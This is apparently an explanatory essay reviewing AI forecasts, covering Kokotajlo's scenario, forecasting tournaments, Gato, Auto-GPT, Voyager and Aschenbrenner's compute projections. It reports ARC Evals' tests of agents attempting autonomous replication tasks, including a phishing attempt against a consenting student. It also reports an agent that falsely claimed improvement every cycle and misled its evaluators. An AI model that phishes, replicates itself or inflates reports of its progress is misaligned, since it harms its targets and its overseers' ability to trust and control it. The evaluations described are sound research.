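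RL of this kind can't reinforce success until the model succeeds at least occasionally, and pretraining gives the model enough skill to do that. If a model solves a task once in 100 attempts, a batch of 100 attempts has a 63% chance of including a success. If it solves the task once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.01%. A language model trained on a lot of code can already solve some ordinary coding tasks when RL begins, whereas the first XLand agents had to start with games that a beginner could win.

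The same training helps with the drifting notes that Kokotajlo described for 2024. His "notes to self" became known as chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. When developers reward a whole attempt based on its result, they reinforce reasoning that keeps the model on course and corrections that bring it back after a mistake. Kokotajlo had expected developers to train whole systems this way, so he was mainly wrong about which tasks they would use.

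He gave Collier two reasons why games lost out. First, visual input is expensive. Most video games are visual, many run in real time, and a model has to turn each image into tokens before processing it. If one image took 250 tokens and the agent looked at the screen four times a second, both invented numbers, an hour of play would take 3.6 million tokens. A person reading at a normal pace gets through about 20,000 tokens of text in that time. Second, games bring in little money. Kokotajlo doubted that OpenAI would earn much more if ChatGPT could play Minecraft with its users, and said that he should have done more "napkin math" about the business.

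Developers probably passed over Diplomacy because it needs human opponents. In Kokotajlo's story, a million people play on the developers' website, whereas a computer can check thousands of coding attempts without waiting for anyone. Customers will also pay for a model that can fix software. The cost of processing images can't explain the choice, since a program can represent the board and the negotiations as text.

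Skill at Diplomacy turned out not to be the bottleneck for working assistants. Meta's Cicero played the game well in 2022, three years ahead of Kokotajlo's schedule, but working assistants did not follow a year later as they do in his story. Kokotajlo commented soon afterwards that the milestone had come sooner than he expected, but in a less general way. In the interview he added that Cicero was "kind of cheating", because its opponents didn't know they were playing an AI. As he remembered it, the developers feared that people who knew would find ways to talk it into giving up its position.

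By 2026, general-purpose models could play games without practicing them, whereas Kokotajlo had expected practice at games to produce general assistants. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June the newer Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. Neither model had special training for the game.

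Everyday errands are a harder test of Kokotajlo's claim that 2026 would be the year of the assistant. In January, Planned Obsolescence gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, handling invitations, replies, food and a budget. In August there was no documented case, although every component seemed to exist, and Planned Obsolescence called the result unclear. Organising a wedding for 100 guests still looked well out of reach. Kokotajlo's prediction has therefore been more accurate for work such as coding, where developers can check results automatically, than for long errands that depend on other people.

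### What other forecasters expected

In the same month as Kokotajlo's essay, Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores for money. *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first results. When the contest opened, the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, they expected 57% and the actual score was 68%.

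The MATH result came out on the day the forecast was due, so a slightly earlier deadline would have made the forecasters look much better. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and they were also cautious. They gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3%, a level that a model reached four years early.

A larger comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to AI results that later happened:

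| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. On the 38 questions that had an answer by then, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly.

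Kokotajlo made no numerical forecasts for these benchmarks, so his accuracy on them can't be scored. His forecasts and the superforecasters' come closest to overlapping on the cost of the largest training run. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the median superforecaster expected it to be $35 million by the end of 2024, while Kokotajlo had written "hundreds of millions" for 2023. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in 2022, so training costs had passed the superforecasters' figure around the time they gave it. By the same estimate, Kokotajlo's figure was too high for GPT-4.

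In the comments on that comparison, Kokotajlo wrote that he was baffled by how low the tournament's forecasts were. He first misread the numbers, then corrected himself to say that the most aggressive forecasters expected $250 million by 2030, not $140 million by 2032. Another commenter replied that the forecasts were low but not ridiculous, since the participants made them before ChatGPT came out and anyone outside OpenAI knew much about GPT-4. Kokotajlo answered that Microsoft had put a billion dollars into OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing power. That information was public, and a forecaster who took it seriously would have expected larger training runs.

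Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Unlike in some other tournaments, the forecasters showed no overall bias towards predicting faster or slower progress. They underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers. One of the compute measures covered the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, so it provides little information about AI training.

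*2025 in AI predictions* (Taylor, 2025) checked a collection of predictions about that year and found that most had overestimated AI. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year, which he defined as proving theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. One user of X predicted a score of 75% on the test Humanity's Last Exam, but the best model Taylor cites got 37.2%.

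Taylor warns that people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to make a notable prediction about it, so her collection isn't a fair sample of opinion. Her own prediction in it was too cautious. Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier that Amodei and some others had been too optimistic, but thought they were clearly outnumbered by people who had dismissed AGI as science fiction. Whether optimists or sceptics have the worse record depends largely on whose forecasts are counted and how far ahead they looked. Forecasts for a single year can be accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, against a result of 40.7%. But the same forecasters underestimated progress on the security test Cybench by 20 percentage points.

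### Judging a forecaster by a famous success

People graded Kokotajlo's essay partly because it already looked good, which makes its success less impressive than it seems. If 100 people had written such scenarios, each with a 2% chance of doing this well by luck, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded, and readers would remember that one. With five people, the chance falls to about 10%. Very few people seem to have published anything as detailed in 2021, so this kind of luck is probably not the main explanation. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had reasoned from existing technology to the obvious next steps, but had been lucky with the exact years.

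A fairer test would count all of a forecaster's predictions. The result of Kokotajlo's XLand forecast from the same summer was much less clear. He also left the boldest part of his 2021 scenario unpublished. He later said that his median for AI timelines had been around 2029, and that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. He had stopped there because he found writing about takeover difficult and confusing.

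Many readers who thought such events were more than 20 years away had found the published years reasonable, which suggests that the accuracy of those years is weak evidence for choosing between short and long timelines. Kokotajlo disagreed. He argued that the abilities in the story were already close to those needed to speed up AI research or take over, and he asked readers to name what was missing. Estimates of the chance of AGI by 2030 varied widely at the time. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists Samotsvety at 31%, while the tournament's superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI existed.

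The tournament also offers some evidence that accuracy about the next few years does not settle whose forecasts to trust about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, so the most accurate forecasters did not consistently support either side. Kokotajlo's second scenario tests his own judgement more directly, and its first results are less favourable. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by his own organisation, the AI Futures Project, found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted.

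## Gato, Auto-GPT and later open-ended trials of agents

Some forecasts jump after one demonstration instead of changing gradually as results come in. In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Between late April and mid-June, the median forecast on Metaculus for a weak form of AGI moved three years closer.

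### One network for 604 tasks

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained Gato, a network with 1.2 billion parameters, on 604 tasks. They converted text, images, button presses and robot movements into tokens, so Gato could learn a game the way a language model learns to write. It learned mostly from recordings of other AI systems, each of which had already mastered one task through reinforcement learning. On more than 450 tasks, Gato reached at least half of the expert score for that task.

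The XLand agents had learned from the results of their own actions, but Gato only imitated recordings of experts. It pressed a button because an expert would probably have pressed it, which works as long as the situation resembles one in the recordings.

On 14 May, the DeepMind researcher Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's creators, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The full thread, printed in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, is less extreme. His list of remaining problems includes memory, efficiency and "innovative data" as well as size. The list is hard to prove wrong because it is so broad that almost any later advance would fit it.

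One article compared Gato to a console with 600 different games, rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. The critic Gary Marcus found it unreliable, and Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* noted that it rarely performed as well as other systems of the time.

The best test of the console comparison is whether learning some tasks helped Gato with others. Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of its training and later fine-tuned it on each. Oliver Sourbut reviewed the results in *Gato’s Generalisation*. Gato learned a new task quickly if its training had included closely related ones. Unrelated training made little difference, except on the Atari game Boxing, where Gato learned less well than an untrained network. Sourbut suspected that the network mostly identified the task and switched to what it had memorised for it.

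Sourbut also noted that DeepMind's Atari networks of the previous decade had needed only about a million parameters to learn a game without demonstrations. At that size, 604 separate networks would have fewer parameters in total than Gato. He wanted Gato tested on many more new tasks, including ones unlike anything in the training data. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) agreed that Gato didn't yet fully benefit from sharing one network, but reported its creators' hypothesis that a larger version would.

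Because training a general agent from scratch is expensive, researchers mostly began to build instead on models already pretrained on text and images, according to *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025). The agent in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) plays games, controls software and moves simulated robots, and it beats or nearly matches many specialist systems. In one test it picked up objects in unfamiliar rooms 83% of the time. When trained by imitation alone, it had recovered poorly from its own mistakes, a known weakness of the method because recordings of experts contain few mistakes to recover from.

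### How far the forecasts moved

The Metaculus question asked when a single system would pass a set of tests. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* lists some of them, including solving SAT maths problems from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A blogger kept a dated log of the median forecast in *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), and The Decoder gives a later one.

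| Date of forecast | Median arrival date |
|---|---|
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 |
| 3 July 2022 | March 2029 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 |

Gato can't explain all of the change in the forecast. The median fell by about ten months in two days in April, before anyone outside DeepMind had seen Gato. The Decoder also reports a median of October 2042 about a year before its article, so the largest drop apparently came before the log began. The median didn't always move earlier. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* later showed a median of September 2027.

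David Johnston, one of the forecasters, explained why he changed his forecast in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, an essay by Jotto999 (2022). He had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in one system, even after it became possible. Gato did combine them, so he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. This was a reasonable response to the wording of the question, but it is little evidence of how capable the next system would be. Kokotajlo thought the Metaculus forecast should have moved earlier, because Gato combined components that researchers had already published.

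Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, mocked the forecasters for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions". He was right in principle that someone who expects their forecast to be 2029 next month should move it towards 2029 now. But Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had published no scored forecasts of his own, so nobody could check whether he had seen the change coming.

As a partial check, in a separate Metaculus question, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), people predicted when the site's top forecasters would expect AGI as of that date. When the question closed in late April, the crowd's median answer was May 2035, with a 50% chance that the answer would fall between May 2031 and October 2040. The top forecasters' answer turned out to be June 2030. The shift surprised the crowd, though some of its 81 members may not have revisited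 their predictions since 2020.

### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Building Gato took a research laboratory, but a year later a programmer could make an agent by writing a scaffold around GPT-4. Toran Richards released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, and Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI three days later. In outline, such a program adds a task list to the usual scaffold loop:

1. The user writes a goal, such as "compare the five best bicycle locks".
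2. The model turns the goal into a list of tasks, beginning with a search for reviews.
3. The model writes an action for the first task, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result.
4. The model revises the list in light of the result and goes back to step 3.

This loop nominally makes the program an agent, but the same model does the work and evaluates whether it succeeded. If the model invents a price for a lock and marks the task as done, every later task builds on that price.

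Even a fairly reliable model fails often in a long loop. If each step has to go right, the calculation is:

chance of success = (reliability per step)^(number of steps)

If an agent has an independent 95% chance of success at each of 20 steps and must complete them all, its chance of finishing is 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, so it fails nearly two times in three. Real tasks can be much longer. *AgencyBench* (2026), a set of 138 tasks drawn from everyday AI use, requires 90 tool uses on average. At 95% reliability per step, the chance of completing 90 steps is about 1%. A 50% chance would require 99.2% reliability per step.

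The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs them. An agent that notices and fixes half its errors fails on only 2.5% of steps, and its chance of completing 20 steps rises to 60%. But an unnoticed error stays in the model's input and can make later steps worse.

### ARC Evals' tests of 2023

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) assessed how close agents of this kind were to autonomous replication and adaptation. An AI with this ability could earn money, buy computing power, install copies of itself and change strategy when one failed. The team at ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each of them 12 tasks that should be easier than autonomous replication and adaptation. Staff judged the results and stepped in when an action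 could have affected real people. They also overrode the models' refusals, because they were testing ability, not willingness.

The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs, all on the four easiest tasks:

| Task | Agents that completed it |
|---|---|
| Find a password in a file system | 4 of 4 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 of 4 |
| Find an election figure on Wikipedia | 2 of 4 |
| List the BBC's most-read articles | 1 of 4 |
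| Eight harder tasks | none |

One of the harder tasks was to obtain a consenting student's Harvard password with a fake email. Early in a run of more than a hundred actions, the agent passed the background research to a copy of itself without mentioning Harvard, so the copy researched someone else with the same name. The agent then wrote a personalised email invitation based on the wrong person's interests. It built an unconvincing login page, tried to find a host for it and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong part of a website.

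For one of the agents, more than half of the unfinished tasks ended in a repetitive loop. Another agent had to make sure that its own scaffold would restart after a crash. To test its solution, it wrote a command that would have shut down the real scaffold if the team had kept it on that machine. Other researchers also found low success rates that year. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) cites a test on realistic websites in which the best GPT-4 agent completed 10.59% of the tasks.

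Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from replicating on their own, but they declined to predict the same for the next generation. They thought scaffolds could improve rapidly, because few people had worked on them. But they didn't expect repetitive loops to decline predictably as models grew.

### Voyager in Minecraft

By then, another GPT-4 agent had shown how much a scaffold could matter. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) gave GPT-4 the general goal of discovering as many different things as possible in Minecraft, without changing the model's parameters. The game has no fixed goal, but players need wooden tools to make stone ones, stone tools to make iron ones, and iron tools to mine diamonds.

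Voyager's automatic curriculum gives GPT-4 a description of the agent's possessions, surroundings and past attempts, and GPT-4 proposes a task that is new but not too hard. GPT-4 then writes a short program for the task. If the program fails, the game returns a message, for example that the agent needs two more planks to make a stick, and GPT-4 revises its code. In one case, GPT-4 tried to make an "acacia axe", received a message that the game has no such item, and made a wooden axe instead. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

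Programs that work go into a skill library, each with a description. For a new task, the scaffold retrieves the five programs with the most relevant descriptions, so a program for fighting zombies can help with spiders.

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with a version of Auto-GPT that they had adapted for the game. The table shows the average number of prompting rounds each system needed in its successful runs.

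| System | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run in three) |

Voyager also found 63 kinds of items, 3.3 times as many as the other systems. Two simpler scaffolds, which had no curriculum to break up the vague goal, never made even a wooden tool. All these systems used GPT-4, so the differences came from their scaffolds.

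Voyager's skill library contributed less than its fame suggests. In a new world, with three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts. Without the library it still succeeded in 11, though usually more slowly. Auto-GPT failed every attempt by itself and succeeded in four with Voyager's library. Three attempts per task is a very small sample. Voyager also had an easier job than a human player because it received the state of the game as text and gave high-level commands, whereas SIMA 2 later played from the screen image.

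### Trials of 2026 and the forecasts made for them

The Pokémon runs of 2026 show how much agents had improved since the loops of 2023. Claude Opus 4.7's run through Pokémon Red took 112,000 steps. An agent that got each step right 99.99% of the time would complete that many without a mistake only once in about 73,000 attempts. Players can recover from most mistakes in the game, for example by retrying a lost battle, but an agent still has to notice that it is stuck and do something different, which the agents of 2023 often couldn't do.

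Planned Obsolescence had made ten forecasts in January, five with about an 80% chance of coming true by the end of the year and five harder ones with about 20%. By mid-August, three of the easier five had probably come true: AI had finished Pokémon, several AI systems had got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models could probably make a passable two-hour visual novel from a short prompt. None of the harder five had clearly come true, although AI systems had proved enough new theorems that the forecast about publishing a mathematics paper was ambiguous.

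If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, there would be about four successes in the first group and one in the second by the end of December. The count in August, with four months left, was already close to that. Planned Obsolescence judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but cautioned that tasks chosen for being easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

Its comparison with human players is more debatable. It estimates a child's brain at 10^15 FLOP per second and a leading model at perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A child who played for 50 hours would use:

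50 × 3,600 × 10^15 = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP

Claude Fable, which finished Pokémon FireRed in about that time, would have to process 450 million tokens to use as much. Planned Obsolescence concludes that Claude learned the game more efficiently. But this comparison leaves out pretraining on web text, which includes many Pokémon guides.

Results are weaker where such knowledge helps less. In the card game Slay the Spire 2, agents with a scaffold built for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal, and every exploratory move uses up part of its budget. According to *Tycho* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 with the standard scaffold scored 4.79 on the 25 public games and 1.52% on a semi-private set. An agent that can spend months on Pokémon may do badly when it has few moves in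 which to learn a new game.

Like Auto-GPT, long-running agents built on better models can still mistake activity for progress. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress* (2026) describes an agent whose self-evaluation accepted every cycle of its work while the actual results stagnated. In a follow-up experiment, the agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, and evaluators who relied on its transcript often believed it. The agent achieved more when a separate program measured the results and made it read the reasons for each rejection before continuing.

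### From one model to the next

A success proves that a particular model and scaffold can do a task at least once, but a failure proves less because someone may get more from the same model. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results set no upper limit on what GPT-4 could do, and Voyager's lead over Auto-GPT shows why. *AI forecasting in 2026* roughly estimates this effect for bots that compete in forecasting tournaments. Good scaffolds added 5 to 11 points per question, while new models added about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold improved scores about as much as six to twelve months of new models.

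Because errors compound across steps, failures on long tasks are especially poor evidence about how the next model will perform. Raising reliability per step from 95% to 99% increases the chance of completing 20 steps from 36% to 82%, and of completing 90 steps from 1% to 40%. Someone who watched the first agent repeatedly fail 90-step tasks would have little warning of how well the second would do. For the same reason, people who see an agent complete a short task may be wrong to expect it to manage a long one.

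Forecasters can make better predictions by testing several generations of models on tasks of many lengths. Kinniment and colleagues recommended extrapolating from performance on a larger set of tasks over time, and METR later did this with its time-horizon measurements.

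## Situational Awareness: adding up orders of magnitude to 2027

When Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, scaffolded agents still often went off course on longer tasks. He predicted that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher, and that developers would get there mostly by continuing what they had done since GPT-2. His argument rests largely on adding up orders of magnitude of effective compute. He counts those gained between GPT-2 and GPT-4, estimates how many more will follow by the end of 2027, and expects a similar jump in ability.

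### Five more OOMs

| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |

The past compute figures come from Epoch AI, which estimated that training GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25. The figures for algorithmic progress are rougher. Aschenbrenner took a trend of about half an OOM a year from studies of image recognition and language models, then checked it against prices. GPT-4 was released at about the same price per token as GPT-3 had been, although it was far more capable. He inferred that algorithms might account for half the growth in effective compute between the two models, and called this calculation naive.

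Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months (about 130,000 minutes) to train, a leading developer in 2027 could train an equally good model in roughly a minute.

The two trends in *Situational Awareness*, each half an OOM a year, add up to only four OOMs in four years. The total reaches five if the count starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, or if developers achieve the upper figure for physical compute.

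Unlike Cotra, Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate how much compute the target requires. He argues that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over OOMs rather than years, and that developers will pass through about ten OOMs this decade before money and easy improvements run short. Someone who spread their probability evenly over the 12 OOMs after GPT-4 would see a 5/12, or 42%, chance of reaching the target within the five OOMs he expected by the end of 2027. The same reasoning implies a long wait if those ten OOMs aren't enough.

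### Unhobbling and the drop-in remote worker

The count covers only the pretrained model. Aschenbrenner thought that models were also "hobbled" by avoidable handicaps, like a person who has to answer every maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. His best evidence that removing these handicaps helps came from METR's tests of GPT-4 on a set of agent tasks. The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks by itself, 20% with the training OpenAI had added by its release, and nearly 40% with later training, tools and a better scaffold.

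Aschenbrenner expected three more changes to turn chatbots into agents. Models would read a company's documents and messages, as a new employee does. They would use a computer as a person does, including joining video calls. They would also think for much longer. At 100 tokens a minute, a person working 40 hours a week thinks through a million tokens in about four weeks, but the models of 2024 could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens. He suggested that a small amount of RL might teach them to plan and correct their mistakes.

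The result would be a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, talks to colleagues and completes projects that take a person weeks. Businesses have to redesign their work to benefit from a chatbot, but they could give this agent a job without doing so. Aschenbrenner therefore thought revenue might jump when the agent arrived, while companies were still adapting to weaker models.

### How researchers estimate effective compute

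Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods, and the gain is the harder part to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two approaches. One is to pick a benchmark score and track the smallest training run that reaches it. If that run hypothetically shrinks from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in two years, efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. The other is to fit a statistical model of how scores depend on compute and release date.

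Both approaches are short of data, because developers often keep their training compute secret and models soon score too high on the benchmarks for them to measure further progress. Across the studies Epoch AI collected, the uncertainty ranges from 1.1-fold to 300-fold improvement a year.

This matters a great deal for the 2027 total:

| Algorithmic progress | OOMs a year | Gain in four years | Total with 2 OOMs of compute | Total with 3 OOMs of compute |
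|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Aschenbrenner's rate | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| His rate | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Double his rate | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Suppose physical compute grows by half an OOM a year from August 2022. If algorithmic progress continues at the rate in *Situational Awareness*, the fifth OOM arrives in August 2027. At half that rate, it arrives in spring 2029, and at double, at the end of 2025.

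*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 review, lists three estimates of algorithmic progress of about three- or fourfold a year, close to Aschenbrenner's. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland's best guess is 6.3-fold. Epoch AI's guess in its newsletter is tenfold, double Aschenbrenner's rate in OOMs, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a 60-fold rate for later models matching abilities that others have already reached. That rate would mean seven OOMs in four years from algorithms alone, but it may be a poor guide to how fast the best models improve.

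Adding compute and algorithmic gains separately also assumes that they are independent. In an experiment that Epoch AI cites, the Transformer, the design behind GPT models, was 6.3 times more efficient than the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A developer who trains larger models therefore gets more from the same invention, and some measured algorithmic progress is a result of growing compute. If compute growth slowed, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, so the low end of Aschenbrenner's range is more likely than if the two were independent.

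This dependence could also undermine the next step of his argument. Aschenbrenner expected the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress, five OOMs or more, into a year. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by a University of Chicago team, reports that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A huge number of researchers sharing a limited supply of chips might not find such advances much faster.

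### From OOMs to school ages

Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. The same number of OOMs again should then produce something like an expert. He admits that the comparison is "difficult and flawed", but his forecast relies on it because the OOM count alone doesn't show which jobs a model could do.

School age is a poor scale for models' ability, since GPT-4 beat most high schoolers on exams but failed at things a child can do, such as noticing that it has been repeating the same action. The comparison also misrepresents how people become useful at work. Aschenbrenner calculates that AI is maturing about three times as fast as a child, so four more years would take it from the equivalent of a 17-year-old to that of a 29-year-old. But a 29-year-old professional is better at the job than a 17-year-old largely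 because of years of practice, which a larger pretraining run doesn't supply.

He replies that performance on many tests improves smoothly with effective compute if researchers choose the right measure, and that people who predicted that progress would stall have repeatedly been wrong. This is good evidence that test scores will keep rising. In a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) agree that compute trends and scaling laws have predictive value. But they point out that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, which makes it hard to track any one ability across five OOMs.

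Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a more precise conversion from compute to capability than school ages do. Its guess is that, for AIs that already match top human professionals, each OOM could yield three times as many copies, running 1.25 times as fast, and an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations within the profession. In a field of two million people, the best in the world is roughly five standard deviations above the median. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4, with an estimated 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5, did about one standard deviation better on exams such as the LSAT.

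By Redwood Research's estimate, the five OOMs in Aschenbrenner's forecast would be worth about six standard deviations, enough to take an AI from the level of a median professional to better than anyone alive. That is more than he needs for an automated researcher, but GPT-4 started below the median professional. It could match people on exams but couldn't do their jobs, and nobody has measured how far below the median it was at real work lasting a month. Redwood Research also says its estimate has "huge error bars".

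The post is mainly about what happens after AI has automated AI research. It assumes the equivalent of a million researchers then, a hundredth of Aschenbrenner's figure, but its median estimate is still six orders of magnitude of progress in the first year. The AIs would then be about four times faster, a thousand times more numerous and seven standard deviations better. These numbers describe the effect of such progress if it happened, but they aren't evidence that enough compute would be available for the experiments.

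### Counting unhobbling separately

Aschenbrenner leaves unhobbling out of his OOM total because it is hard to put on the same scale. Yet he cites estimates that do so, including one that tools, scaffolds and similar techniques typically match the gains from 5 to 30 times more training compute on many benchmarks, or another 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs.

A forecaster can easily count these gains twice. Better training data and post-training can be classed as unhobbling, because they make a model more useful, or as algorithmic progress, because they reduce the compute needed for a given score. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate explicitly includes post-training, and Epoch AI argues in its newsletter that better data probably accounts for much of the improvement. A forecaster who uses that estimate and then adds a separate jump for reasoning models counts part of the improvement twice.

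The METR result shows that unhobbling produces real gains, since the base model stayed the same, but it doesn't show that those gains are independent of the base model. A scaffold that lets a model check its own work helps only if the model can recognise a mistake, as Auto-GPT's failures demonstrated.

### Power, chips, data and money

Aschenbrenner thought electricity would be the tightest limit. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he extends the compute trend to a 2030 training cluster that draws 100 gigawatts. Running it all year would take 876 terawatt-hours, about 21% of US electricity production. He proposes powering it with natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania already produce enough gas to generate almost 150 gigawatts, and he estimates that 40 drilling rigs could add the 1,200 wells needed for the cluster in less than a year. Building the power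 plants would be harder and cost around $100 billion.

Developers may not need all that power in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how they could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across sites near 23 existing gas plants, connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. That would be enough for the cluster Aschenbrenner projects for 2028, but not for his 2030 cluster.

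Aschenbrenner worried less about chips, because AI used under 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the main manufacturer. Memory and the packaging that connects it to the processors were already scarce, but he thought manufacturers could expand both fairly easily. By 2030, though, the growth he projected would require four times TSMC's 2024 capacity.

Of the possible limits, Aschenbrenner took data most seriously. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and one filtered copy of the public web contained about 30 trillion. Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundred times more compute requires ten times more text, or 150 trillion tokens. Repeating text helps for a while, but the benefit almost disappears after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner argued that models skim text once, while a student works through a textbook slowly, tries problems and learns from failures. Synthetic data and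 RL might let models learn in a similar way. He conceded "a very real chance things stall out" if this failed.

He expected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. He noted that private British railway investment in the 1840s totaled about 40% of a year's GDP. The comparison shows that economies can afford such a boom, but investors will pay for each larger cluster only if the last one earned enough.

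### The projection against 2025 and 2026

His forecasts for hardware and spending have held up well:

| Quantity | Aschenbrenner's projection | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run by mid-2025, compared with GPT-4 | about 1.5 OOMs more | about 1.4 OOMs more |
| Largest cluster or data centre in 2026 | about 1 million H100 chips | 1.5 million H100 equivalents |
| Its power supply | about 1 gigawatt | approaching 1 gigawatt |
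| AI investment in 2026 | about $500 billion worldwide | nearly $700 billion from the largest cloud companies |

The training run is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and lists as the largest known. The comparison uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, near the middle of Aschenbrenner's range. The data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The investment figure comes from Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and some of that money pays for maintenance and future capacity.

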